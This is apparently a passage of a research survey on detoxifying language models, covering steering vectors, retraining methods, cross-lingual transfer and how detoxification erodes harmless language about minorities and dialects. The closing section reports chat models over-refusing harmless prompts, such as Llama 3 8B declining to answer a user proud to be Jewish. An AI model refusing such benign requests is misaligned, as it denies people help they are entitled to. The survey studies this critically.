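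Two of the three corpora are also not fully independent of each other. ToxiGen and Implicit Hate both concern hostility towards groups, and in this experiment Vicuna-13B rewrote both with the same two prompts. In the toxic prompt, Vicuna was asked for examples for "offensive language classification", which could easily have made coded statements more explicit. A vector from Vicuna's ToxiGen paraphrases may work on its Implicit Hate paraphrases partly because both sets reflect how Vicuna writes when asked to be offensive. ParaDetox doesn't have this problem, and the results on it depend on the model.

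Wang, Chen and colleagues tested only ToxiGen as a source. The reverse transfer, from ParaDetox to ToxiGen, would probably be harder, since a vector that captures swearing has little to change in statements without any. They also don't say which corpus they used to choose the heads in the transfer test. If it was the test corpus, only the vectors came from a different corpus, and someone without data from the test corpus could expect a smaller reduction in toxicity.

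A small human evaluation supports the basic method but did not test transfer, because none of the three model versions compared used a vector from another corpus. Two of the researchers rated LLaMA's continuations of 60 prompts, 20 from each corpus, without knowing which version had produced them. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 for the unsteered model, 0.203 with ITI and 0.184 with the new method. Each version received 120 ratings, so the fall from 0.240 to 0.184 amounts to about seven fewer toxic ratings. The raters disagreed on 13 per cent of the outputs.

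Perplexity may also understate how much detoxification harms a model's other abilities. With 36 heads and a strength of 5, LLaMA's accuracy on a set of school-level maths problems fell from 51.4 to 46.7 per cent, though its perplexity on ParaDetox rose only from 13.0 to 13.4.

One variant in the study further trains the selected heads on ToxiGen before steering them. For LLaMA with 36 heads, this improved the score on Implicit Hate from 0.216 to 0.205 and on ParaDetox from 0.363 to 0.359. With 18 heads, it helped on Implicit Hate but made ParaDetox slightly worse. The study doesn't report the trained model's scores on those corpora without steering, so it is unclear how much the training alone contributed.

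### One toxic direction or several?

If all toxicity lay along one direction, a vector from any reasonable corpus would work on any other. The ratios near 1 for LLaMA are consistent with a single direction, but *DAPI* reports results that seem to contradict it. Its method uses separate probe vectors for insults, obscenity, threats and attacks on identity groups, and at each token subtracts the one most similar to the model's current activations. The table compares this method with a single probe vector on GPT-2 Large. The vectors come from Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, and Perspective both sorts the test prompts into categories and scores the output.

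| Type of prompt | Comments of this type in the source corpus | Toxicity, unsteered | Reduction with one vector | Reduction with several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 8,449 | 0.455 | 48% | 53% |
| Insults | 7,877 | 0.378 | 47% | 71% |
| Attacks on identity | 1,405 | 0.465 | 32% | 70% |
| Threats | 478 | 0.534 | 41% | 72% |

A single vector was thus least effective against attacks on identity, the category closest to what ToxiGen, Implicit Hate and DGHS contain. *DAPI* attributes this to the imbalance in the source corpus, which has many more insults and obscenities. That is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. The single vector worked better on threats than on identity attacks, even though threats are the rarest category, and insults benefited from separate vectors almost as much as threats did, despite being common.

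The number of directions may not be the main reason for the improvement, since much of it came from one vector for miscellaneous toxicity. *DAPI* removed parts of the method, apparently one after another. Removing adjustable strength raised toxicity from 0.089 to 0.140. Removing a penalty that pushes the category vectors apart left it at 0.140, although this penalty had lowered their average cosine from about 0.36 to 0.25. Removing a fifth vector, which came from 5,707 toxic comments that belong to none of the named categories, raised toxicity to 0.274. The four named categories alone therefore did worse than the single vector, which scored 0.224.

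*CausalDetox* also tried vectors tailored to each input, computed mostly from the ToxiGen pairs that most resemble it. If different kinds of hostility needed very different vectors, the most closely matched pairs should have worked best. For LLaMA with 36 heads, a vector based mostly on the 256 nearest pairs gave a toxicity of 0.173, slightly lower than the global vector's 0.183, but it raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. With only the 64 nearest pairs, toxicity was 0.236, only a little below the 0.250 measured without steering. An average over few pairs is noisier, which may have outweighed any gain from the closer match.

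In a related control, Wang, Chen and colleagues shuffled the harmless texts among the 256 neighbours, so that each toxic text had the wrong partner. Toxicity returned to 0.248, and they conclude that the semantic match within pairs produces the effect. Their formula doesn't support this. It takes a plain average of the differences, and

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(h_{\pi(i)} - t_i\big) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i$$

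for any reordering $\pi$ of the same $k$ harmless texts. Shuffling can't change such a vector. The reported collapse must have another cause, perhaps that the shuffle brought in texts from outside the neighbourhood or that the actual code weights the pairs by similarity.

### Many neurons, one axis

Lee and colleagues thought that DPO works mainly by keeping a few toxic MLP vectors from activating. Yang and colleagues tested this in the model without DPO by setting the 256 neurons whose vectors most resemble the probe to their average activations in the DPO model. This achieved only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's toxicity reduction, depending on the model. After DPO, 52 to 58 per cent of all MLP neurons pushed the activations less towards the toxic direction, and the rest pushed them more. The reduction in toxicity is the small net result of these opposing changes.

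That finding doesn't imply that there are several kinds of toxicity, since Yang and colleagues measured every change along the same Jigsaw probe. They also built a steering method from that direction. It slightly changes the activations of many neurons, each according to whether its vector points towards or away from the probe. At the gentlest of the three settings they report, toxicity was as low as with DPO or lower in all four models, and perplexity hardly changed, although the output overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia text. Subtracting the same probe vector from the last layer left toxicity higher than DPO did and raised perplexity. So when a direction from another corpus fails, the cause may be how it was applied rather than the corpus.

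This may also help explain why ToxiGen vectors worked in *CausalDetox* even though *From Directions to Cones*, discussed in the previous section, found no valid toxic direction with ToxiGen. *From Directions to Cones* tried to make a safety-trained model write toxic text, which is a different task from steering a model away from toxicity. Its vector also came from unpaired statements, so it could have included differences in subject, whereas the Vicuna paraphrases keep the subject roughly constant within each pair.

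The direction also depends on the model's original training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained versions of a small model, Olmo-1B, on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text wrote more toxic output before steering, but their representation of toxicity overlapped less with other features. Steering them then gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability, on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. A vector from such a model should contain less of the source corpus's topics and style, and so might transfer better. Differences in training data could be one reason why the same ToxiGen pairs worked so much better for LLaMA than for Mistral on ParaDetox, but nobody has tested this.

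## Do retrained and reweighted models stay less toxic on unseen corpora?

Retraining a model on one corpus, or using the corpus to reweight the model's token probabilities, often lowers toxicity on prompts about other groups of people and sometimes on prompts in other languages. The effect is much less clear when the test corpus defines toxicity differently, because the main studies of these methods kept the same definition while changing nearly everything else.

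### Detoxifying text from GPT-2

Lu and colleagues wanted a single text that could detoxify any model. Their method, UniDetox, starts by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on 25,150 DGHS examples, which produces a toxic model. The original GPT-2 XL then writes 640 texts of up to 256 tokens. At each step, every candidate token gets a score for how much more probable it is in the original model than in the toxic one:

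$$s(x_t) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

This technique is called contrastive decoding. A token with a probability of 0.2 in the original model and 0.05 in the toxic one scores log 4. But a token with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001 would score higher, at log 10, even though it probably makes no sense in the sentence. Lu and colleagues therefore rule out any token less than a tenth as probable as the original model's top choice. Finally, they fine-tune the target model on the 640 texts.

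It isn't obvious why this should help, because ordinary GPT-2 XL text is almost as harmless. The average Detoxify score is 0.003 for the special texts and 0.008 for ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues explain the effect with the toxic vector $\tau$, the change in weights that turned the original model into the toxic one. If that change is small, then

$$s(x) \approx -\tau \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

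The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on text $x$ moves the weights. Suppose the toxic fine-tuning changed two weights by (2, 0). A text with gradient (−1, 1) then scores 2, and a text with gradient (1, 1) scores −2. Contrastive decoding favours the higher-scoring text, and training on that text moves the first weight away from its toxic value.

### Groups that the source corpus left out

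Some of the ToxiGen test prompts concerned the kinds of group covered by the DGHS examples, and the rest concerned people with disabilities, whom those examples left out. Lu and colleagues call the disability prompts "out of distribution".

They compared UniDetox with DExperts, with task arithmetic, which subtracts a multiple of $\tau$ from the weights directly, and with LM-Steer. LM-Steer learns a matrix $W$ from toxic text and uses it to shift each token's embedding $e$ (the vector that represents the token) during generation:

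$$e' = e - \epsilon W e$$

Each cell below gives the Perspective toxicity probability for prompts about the familiar kinds of group, followed by the probability for the disability prompts.

| Model | No intervention | UniDetox | DExperts | LM-Steer | Task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41, 0.26 | 0.25, 0.16 | 0.37, 0.21 | 0.32, unclear | 0.37, 0.23 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.13, 0.06 | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.44, 0.40 |
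| Falcon-7B | 0.44, 0.35 | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.10 | 0.37, 0.22 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.42, 0.27 | 0.14, 0.09 | 0.26, 0.14 | 0.19, 0.13 | 0.42, 0.27 |

(For LM-Steer on GPT-2 XL, the study prints 0.32 in both columns, probably by mistake.)

The methods worked about as well on disability as on the groups in the source corpus. UniDetox lowered the toxicity probability by 39, 81, 61 and 67 per cent on those groups, and by 38, 91, 71 and 67 per cent on disability. The other methods showed much the same pattern where they had any effect.

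The choice of method mattered far more than whether the source corpus covered the group. All four methods learned from the same DGHS examples, yet Falcon's toxicity probability on the groups DGHS covers ranged from 0.11 with DExperts to 0.37 with task arithmetic. On LLaMA2, UniDetox removed two thirds of the toxicity and task arithmetic removed none, although the derivation above suggests that they should behave alike. One reason is that task arithmetic damaged LLaMA2's fluency so quickly that the researchers could subtract only a small multiple of $\tau$. Another is that the derivation applies only to GPT-2 XL, which wrote the text, and doesn't predict how the text will affect a different model.

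Part of the improvement does not come from DGHS. As a control, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary text that GPT-2 XL generated without the toxic model. This lowered OPT's toxicity probability from 0.68 to 0.48 on the familiar groups and from 0.67 to 0.41 on disability. A gentler version of UniDetox with the same learning rate (the size of each training step) lowered it to 0.37 and 0.28, so ordinary text produced about two thirds of that reduction. GPT-2 XL is much less toxic than OPT, and imitating it may be enough to help. Ordinary text also helped Falcon but not LLaMA2, so UniDetox's advantage on LLaMA2 must come from the contrast with the toxic model.

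The disability prompts weren't entirely new either. Lu and colleagues chose UniDetox's settings by its average toxicity on a ToxiGen validation set that included disability. Hate speech about other groups also often uses insults about disability, so the source corpus may well contain some of the relevant vocabulary.

The stronger version of UniDetox also made LLaMA2's outputs more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.42 to 0.24, and lowered its MMLU accuracy from 41.7 to 36.3 per cent. On the chat version of LLaMA2, the gentler setting raised toxicity as scored by Detoxify, from 0.39 to 0.44 on the familiar groups and from 0.26 to 0.30 on disability. Training on GPT-2's text probably undid some of the chat model's safety training.

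### Training on a rewritten corpus

The researchers behind *Detoxification for LLM* used the same groups for training and testing, but rewrote the hateful DGHS sentences and trained models on the results. Their method, HSPD, uses Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write a harmless version of each sentence. A still smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on the DGHS sentences, serves as the toxic model. At each token, HSPD measures the gap $\delta$ between the two models' predictions and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

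$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

A gap of 0.1 gives a strength of 0.09, and a gap of 1 gives 0.41. HSPD then lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most relative to the rewriting model. A higher $\alpha$ lowers more scores, and by a larger amount. HSPD writes 18 versions of each sentence at six temperatures and keeps the one with the highest average of Detoxify's non-toxicity score and similarity to the original. The target models then train on 640 of these rewrites.

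The table gives the toxicity probability in the same format as before, but with Detoxify as the scorer. The researchers reran the older methods themselves.

| Model | No intervention | HSPD | UniDetox | DExperts | LM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54, 0.40 | 0.18, 0.19 | 0.42, 0.25 | 0.48, 0.36 | 0.42, 0.33 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79, 0.84 | 0.16, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.18 | 0.60, 0.59 | 0.75, 0.80 |
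| Falcon-7B | 0.59, 0.56 | 0.13, 0.15 | 0.31, 0.28 | 0.29, 0.25 | 0.39, 0.33 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59, 0.55 | 0.16, 0.18 | 0.28, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.36 | 0.46, 0.41 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.20, 0.24 | 0.35, 0.39 | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.38, 0.40 | | |

According to the study's abstract, HSPD reduced GPT-2 XL's toxicity from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score with UniDetox. The unmodified model scored 0.54.

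HSPD has the lowest toxicity in almost every comparison, but it transfers slightly less well than UniDetox did in Lu and colleagues' tests. For all six models, it reduces toxicity less on disability than on the familiar groups, by 2 to 14 percentage points. UniDetox's text barely affected Qwen2.5-7B, so a text that detoxifies several older models won't necessarily work on a newer one.

Detoxify was used both to choose the rewrites and to score the trained models, which probably makes HSPD look better than it is. In a simpler version that chose among three rewrites at one temperature, GPT-2 XL scored 0.28 and 0.30, against 0.18 and 0.19 for the full method. Some of that difference may come from choosing text that Detoxify happens to rate as less toxic. HSPD's fluency results are also worse than UniDetox's. LLaMA2's perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4 with HSPD but fell slightly with UniDetox.

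A more serious problem is that one of the printed rewrites removes a slur but is still hate speech under the DGHS definition. The original uses the slur to claim that Jewish people are in charge, and the rewrite reads "the Jews have taken control". A model trained on such rewrites could learn to express the same hostility politely, and a scorer that is weak on implicit toxicity might rate its output as non-toxic.

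### What "out of distribution" leaves out

*Detoxification for LLM* explicitly limits "out of distribution" to an unseen category of toxicity, and leaves a stricter test on other data sources for future work. Its own test goes slightly further than that description suggests, because all the test prompts come from ToxiGen, whose machine-written statements mostly avoid slurs, while people wrote the DGHS sentences. Both studies therefore changed the type of text as well as the targeted group.

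Neither study tested a corpus with a clearly different definition of toxicity, since DGHS and ToxiGen are both about groups. The scorers use Jigsaw's broader definition, but they scored only continuations of statements about groups, so the results provide little evidence about profanity or personal insults.

Neither study trained a model on ToxiGen itself or added examples about disability to the source corpus. Without one of these comparisons, we cannot calculate a transfer ratio and see how much the missing data would have helped.

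### English training, other languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a text but keeps most of its meaning. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on the 24,576 English pairs that Lee and colleagues had made with their Jigsaw probe. They tested the models in 17 languages with prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual set of about 1,000 prompts. Some of these are professional translations from RealToxicityPrompts, and others were written to elicit culture-specific toxicity.

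| Model | Toxicity probability before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8%, 3.9% | 18.7, 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6%, 6.3% | 18.6, 25.4 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2%, 14.5% | 19.1, 21.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5%, 21.4% | 14.3, 17.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2%, 20.1% | 16.3, 19.9 |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8%, 23.2% | 15.8, 18.3 |

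Toxicity fell substantially in every model, though less in the larger ones. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to the training method they used for the larger models, which adjusted less than 2 per cent of the parameters. In mGPT, the reduction was smallest for Hindi, Korean and Czech.

Li and colleagues attribute this to languages sharing much of a model's mechanism for toxicity. Across several languages, the same MLP neurons respond to toxic prompts and add vectors that promote toxic words, and English training makes these neurons less active. However, Yang and colleagues found that such neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect in English. Li and colleagues also report that the benefit for a language correlates strongly with how well the model matches English sentences with their translations into that language. This makes sense if English training helps most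 where the model represents the two languages similarly.

A translated prompt has the same topic, target and kind of abuse as the original. Perspective scored all 17 languages, so the nominal definition of toxicity also stayed the same, although the classifier's errors vary between languages. The experiment is therefore good evidence that detoxification can still work after a complete change of vocabulary, but weak evidence about how it would do on a corpus in which different things count as toxic. The prompts written for particular cultures come closer to testing this, but the averages combine them with the translations.

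### When the training itself fails

In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) got much less consistent results. They fine-tuned four multilingual models on just 300 neutral sentences in one language, taken from a multilingual version of ParaDetox. They then had the models complete toxic and neutral sentences in several languages. The table gives the average Perspective score, multiplied by 100, for Aya Expanse 8B on sentences held out from training.

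| Training language | Toxic prompts | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 10.5 |
| Spanish | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| German | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Arabic | 19.7 | 15.1 |
| Russian | 21.7 | 11.9 |
| English | 26.2 | 21.0 |
| Hindi | 31.2 | 22.7 |
| Chinese | 33.4 | 23.7 |

Training on Spanish nearly halved toxicity on toxic prompts, while training on English, Hindi or Chinese increased it. On neutral prompts, toxicity rose whatever the training language. Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on similar scripts and on how much of each language was in the model's original training data. The poor result for English, which shares a script with Spanish and German, doesn't fit that explanation well. They write that English training reduced toxicity by 2.34 points on a related set of prompts, but their table lists that figure for Arabic and an increase of 1.97 for English.

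The failures may have causes other than poor transfer. After training on neutral English sentences, BLOOM became more toxic even in English, with its toxicity score rising from 19.7 to 35.1. In mT5-large, another of the four models, toxicity fell by about 16 points on average regardless of the training language. This suggests a general change in how the model writes, especially as the researchers also report worse perplexity.

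Both studies tested Aya-23 8B and the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM after training them in English. Average toxicity fell by about 60 per cent in both models in Li and colleagues' experiment, but rose slightly in Beniwal and colleagues', from 23.0 to 23.3 and from 19.9 to 20.3. The studies used different prompts, but the difference in training is a more likely explanation for the gap. Li and colleagues used DPO with thousands of pairs that contrasted toxic with non-toxic text, while Beniwal and colleagues used neutral sentences, which gave the models no examples of what to avoid.

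Multilingual tests also need to check that a model can still write in the test language. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) selected models that could write reasonably well in the test languages and measured fluency on prompts unrelated to bias or toxicity. Li and colleagues measured perplexity only on continuations of RTP-LX prompts, which could miss damage to ordinary writing.

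### Rewriting sentences from other datasets

Systems that rewrite toxic sentences must preserve the content as well as remove the abuse. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained two language models on ParaDetox and tested them on two other datasets. One was the training data for DetoxLLM, an earlier rewriting system; ChatGPT wrote the civil versions in that dataset. The other was a text detoxification dataset from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

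They first fine-tuned each model on a fifth of the ParaDetox pairs, leaving out pairs whose meanings differed too much. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote several versions $o$ of each toxic sentence $s$ and received a reward for each:

$$R(s,o) = \lambda\,\text{NonToxic}(o) + \text{Sim}(s,o)$$

The training makes versions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. It needs only toxic sentences and automatic scores, not human rewrites, so the model doesn't have to imitate one particular answer.

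In the table, the first number in each cell is a combined score out of 100 for civility, similarity to the toxic original and fluency. The second is the percentage of outputs that a classifier labelled non-toxic.

| Rewrites from | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM data | Hugging Face data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset itself | 65.4, 95.5% | 43.0, 97.1% | 40.0, 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on all of ParaDetox | 65.4, 86.1% | 44.5, 64.5% | 68.7, 86.4% |
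| Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement learning | 69.6, 96.0% | 51.3, 71.0% | 72.7, 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on all of ParaDetox | 66.9, 90.3% | 40.6, 64.5% | 65.6, 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with reinforcement learning | 68.3, 93.7% | 51.9, 73.9% | 71.4, 91.2% |
| DetoxLLM | 54.7, 95.4% | 46.1, 95.0% | 55.6, 94.2% |

On the DetoxLLM data, the share of successful rewrites dropped by 20 to 25 points for the models trained with reinforcement learning. DetoxLLM, which had trained on that dataset, made 95 per cent of its sentences non-toxic but changed their meaning so much that its combined score was lower than theirs. Whether the models trained on other data did better or worse than DetoxLLM depends on how much preserving meaning should count.

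Yu and colleagues acknowledge that both foreign datasets have "relatively low annotation quality". This undermines their claim to beat the datasets' original annotations, since only 60 per cent of the Hugging Face rewrites passed as non-toxic. The poor annotations have less effect on the models' own scores, which don't use those rewrites. The unexpectedly high combined scores on the Hugging Face data could mean that its sentences are easier. A model can score well on a nearly harmless sentence by leaving it almost unchanged.

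They also argue that generalisation comes mainly from reinforcement learning. Qwen gained only 1.3 points on ParaDetox but 11.4 and 5.8 on the other datasets, which supports this. Llama gained 4.3 points on ParaDetox and 6.9 and 3.9 on the others, so its improvement was hardly specific to new data. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of removing poor training pairs.

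The systems still do poorly on web addresses, usernames and emojis, which are common in the DetoxLLM data, and on implicit toxicity, which is rare in ParaDetox. A classifier trained on Jigsaw data scored the rewrites on all three datasets, so the scores can't show whether the rewrites would count as non-toxic under another definition of toxicity.

### Which kind of transfer has evidence?

| Source of the detoxification | What changed in the test | Result | New definition? |
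|---|---|---|---|
| UniDetox, DExperts, LM-Steer and task arithmetic with DGHS | Target group and type of text | Similar percentage reductions on familiar and new groups, where the method worked | No |
| HSPD with DGHS | Target group and type of text | Large reductions, slightly smaller on new groups | No |
| DPO on English pairs (Li and colleagues) | Language | Large average reductions in all six models | No |
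| 300 neutral sentences (Beniwal and colleagues) | Language | From a fall of about two thirds to a clear increase, depending on model and training language | No |
| Rewriting with ParaDetox (Yu and colleagues) | Dataset | Success falls from about 95% to 71–74% on one dataset and 89–91% on the other | Not tested separately |

No family of methods clearly transfers better than the others. DExperts, which reweights probabilities, and UniDetox, which retrains the model, both performed well on the unseen groups. The language experiments tested only retraining and had opposite results, which shows that a method's family is a poor guide to how well it will transfer. Rewriting may depend more on matching data. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rewriting systems transferred poorly between languages, and Edman and colleagues found that training on other corpora did not improve rewriting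 on ParaDetox.

*CausalDetox* came closer to testing a change in the definition of toxicity, because it applied steering vectors from ToxiGen to ParaDetox and compared them with ParaDetox's own vectors. Retraining and reweighting need the same comparison. Researchers could build one toxic model from DGHS and another from the toxic half of ParaDetox, use each with DExperts, and test both versions on prompts that elicit profanity, personal insults and polite hostility to groups. Human raters would then need to judge the outputs under both corpora's definitions.

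## What harmless language disappears with the toxicity?

Detoxification can make a model worse at harmless language about minority groups or in their dialects. The cause is often the source corpus, where a word such as "gay" may appear mostly in insults.

| | Toxic | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Sentences with "gay" | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Share with "gay" | 6% | 0.4% | 1% |

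Of all the sentences, 10 per cent are toxic, but 60 per cent of sentences containing "gay" are. The word therefore predicts toxicity even if every label is correct. If the models' probabilities for the word match the shares in the table, "gay" has a probability of 0.01 under the base model and 0.06 under the model trained on toxic sentences. If "tall" has a probability of 0.01 under both, DExperts with $\beta = 1$ lowers the odds of "My brother is gay" against "My brother is tall" from 1:1 to 1:6. Steering has a similar problem, because the average difference between toxic and harmless sentences includes part of the word's vector.

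A scorer with the same bias scores this loss as an improvement. Suppose 50 of a model's outputs mention gay people, 10 of them abusively, and the scorer flags all 50. If detoxification leaves 5 such outputs, one of them abusive, the number of flags falls by 45, although only 9 of the lost outputs were abusive. Perspective once had this bias. Hartmann and colleagues note that it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests.

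The labels are often wrong for text written in dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Sap and colleagues trained models on widely used hate-speech corpora. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a bias against the dialect in all five Twitter corpora they examined.

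### Four methods and two dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested whether such biases reach the detoxified model. They used Civil Comments to detoxify GPT-2 medium in four ways: further training on harmless comments, PPLM, GeDi, and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations.

They then measured perplexity on three sets of harmless tweets. One set was in African American English, and another contained equivalent tweets in "White-Aligned English". The third had 1,000 tweets that each contained at least one of 26 words for minority groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They left the output filter out of this test because it doesn't alter the model's probabilities.

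The other three methods raised perplexity on all the tweets, but more on those that were in African American English or named a group. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that named a group. The dialect comparison is better controlled because the content stays the same, whereas tweets that name a group also differ in topic.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African American English and on White-aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English. At the strongest GeDi setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high, though few people would want to use a model at such an extreme setting.

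Xu and colleagues also had crowd workers compare the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also reduced quality, more so in African American English. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often in African American English as in White-aligned English. One prompt began with the writer confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi continued the African American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, but the ratings are consistent with the perplexities.

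### What a training-data filter does to each group

Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained without the text a filter had removed. Their strictest filter removed every web document with a Perspective score above 0.05, which left 22 per cent of the collection. Perspective scored 28 per cent of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15 per cent of White-aligned tweets, so a filter of this kind probably removes a larger share of text in that dialect. Only 0.07 per cent of the documents were in African American English before filtering.

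They measured loss per token, the logarithm of perplexity, and compared each filtered model with the standard one on the same text, because the standard model already had a higher loss on African American English (5.53) than on White-aligned English (4.77). Filtering raised the loss everywhere, but more for African American English than for White-aligned English. It also created some disparities that the standard model didn't have. On Wikipedia sentences from BOLD, the standard model did equally well on female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), while the filtered models did worse on female actors. Among the four ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted best.

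Identity terms also became more common among the outputs that Perspective still flagged. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 per cent of the standard model's flagged outputs and in 30.2 per cent of the strictly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32 per cent to be false alarms, 34 per cent toxic and the rest unclear.

Perspective also saw a difference between dialects that people did not. The table shows results for continuations of tweets.

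| Measure and model | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective toxicity probability, standard model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective toxicity probability, strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating, standard model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human rating, strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The human ratings come from 100 continuations per cell and have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so a modest difference could go undetected. Even so, the ratings do not support Perspective's ranking of the dialects.

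Loss can also miss severe bias. Suppose an output filter accepts a text $x$ with probability $c(x)$, which is never below a small number $\epsilon$. If $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate, the filtered model writes $x$ with probability

$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z} \ge \epsilon\,p(x)$$

because $Z$ is at most 1. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and 100 tokens, that is 0.18. A filter that rejected virtually every text about actresses would stay within this limit, although the model would almost never write about them. A large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out. Counting how often the model's outputs mention each group would catch this case.

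### Does the effect persist in newer models?

No test seems to compare current models before and after detoxification in this way. But newer studies show that many of the filters, scorers and chat models that could cause or display the effect still treat groups differently.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training-data filters and three guard models on sentences from the web. For each group, the table gives the percentage of sentences mentioning it that a system flagged.

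| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Shutterstock (list of sexual words) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma (classifier trained on Jigsaw data) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT (classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
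| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups, but their figures show this clearly only for the guard models and the list of sexual words. Dolma, the system most similar to the scorers used in most detoxification studies, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often.

Even that is hard to interpret, because the percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. Suppose Dolma flags 50 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the word list flags another 100 about the first group and 200 about the second. Among the flagged sentences, Dolma's rate is 33 per cent for the first group and 20 per cent for the second, although it flagged the same share of all sentences about each group.

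In a sample of 500 sentences, two linguistics students would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of those the guard models flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these shares are probably too high for flagged text in general.

Replacing Perspective with a language model doesn't remove the dialect problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models gave texts in African American English higher toxicity ratings, by 0.091 points on average. The problem may also enter during training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which rate a chat model's answers during training, tend to give text in the dialect lower scores than other text.

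Chat models can lose harmless language by refusing to respond. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models, mostly from 2023 to early 2025, on ToxiGen's harmless statements and on prompts from BOLD.

| Model | Harmless ToxiGen statements refused | BOLD prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 0.5% |
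| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.3% | 0.06% |

When a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B refused to reply on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. Some other refusals may be justified, because most of ToxiGen's labels describe the examples in GPT-3's prompt and not the statement it generated, so a statement labelled harmless may be toxic.

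The large differences between models suggest that safety doesn't require losing harmless language. On OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, models' refusal rates on harmless requests had almost no correlation with their compliance rates on harmful ones (−0.03). Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8 per cent of the harmless requests and Llama 3 8B refused 11.1 per cent, yet both complied with well under 1 per cent of the harmful ones.

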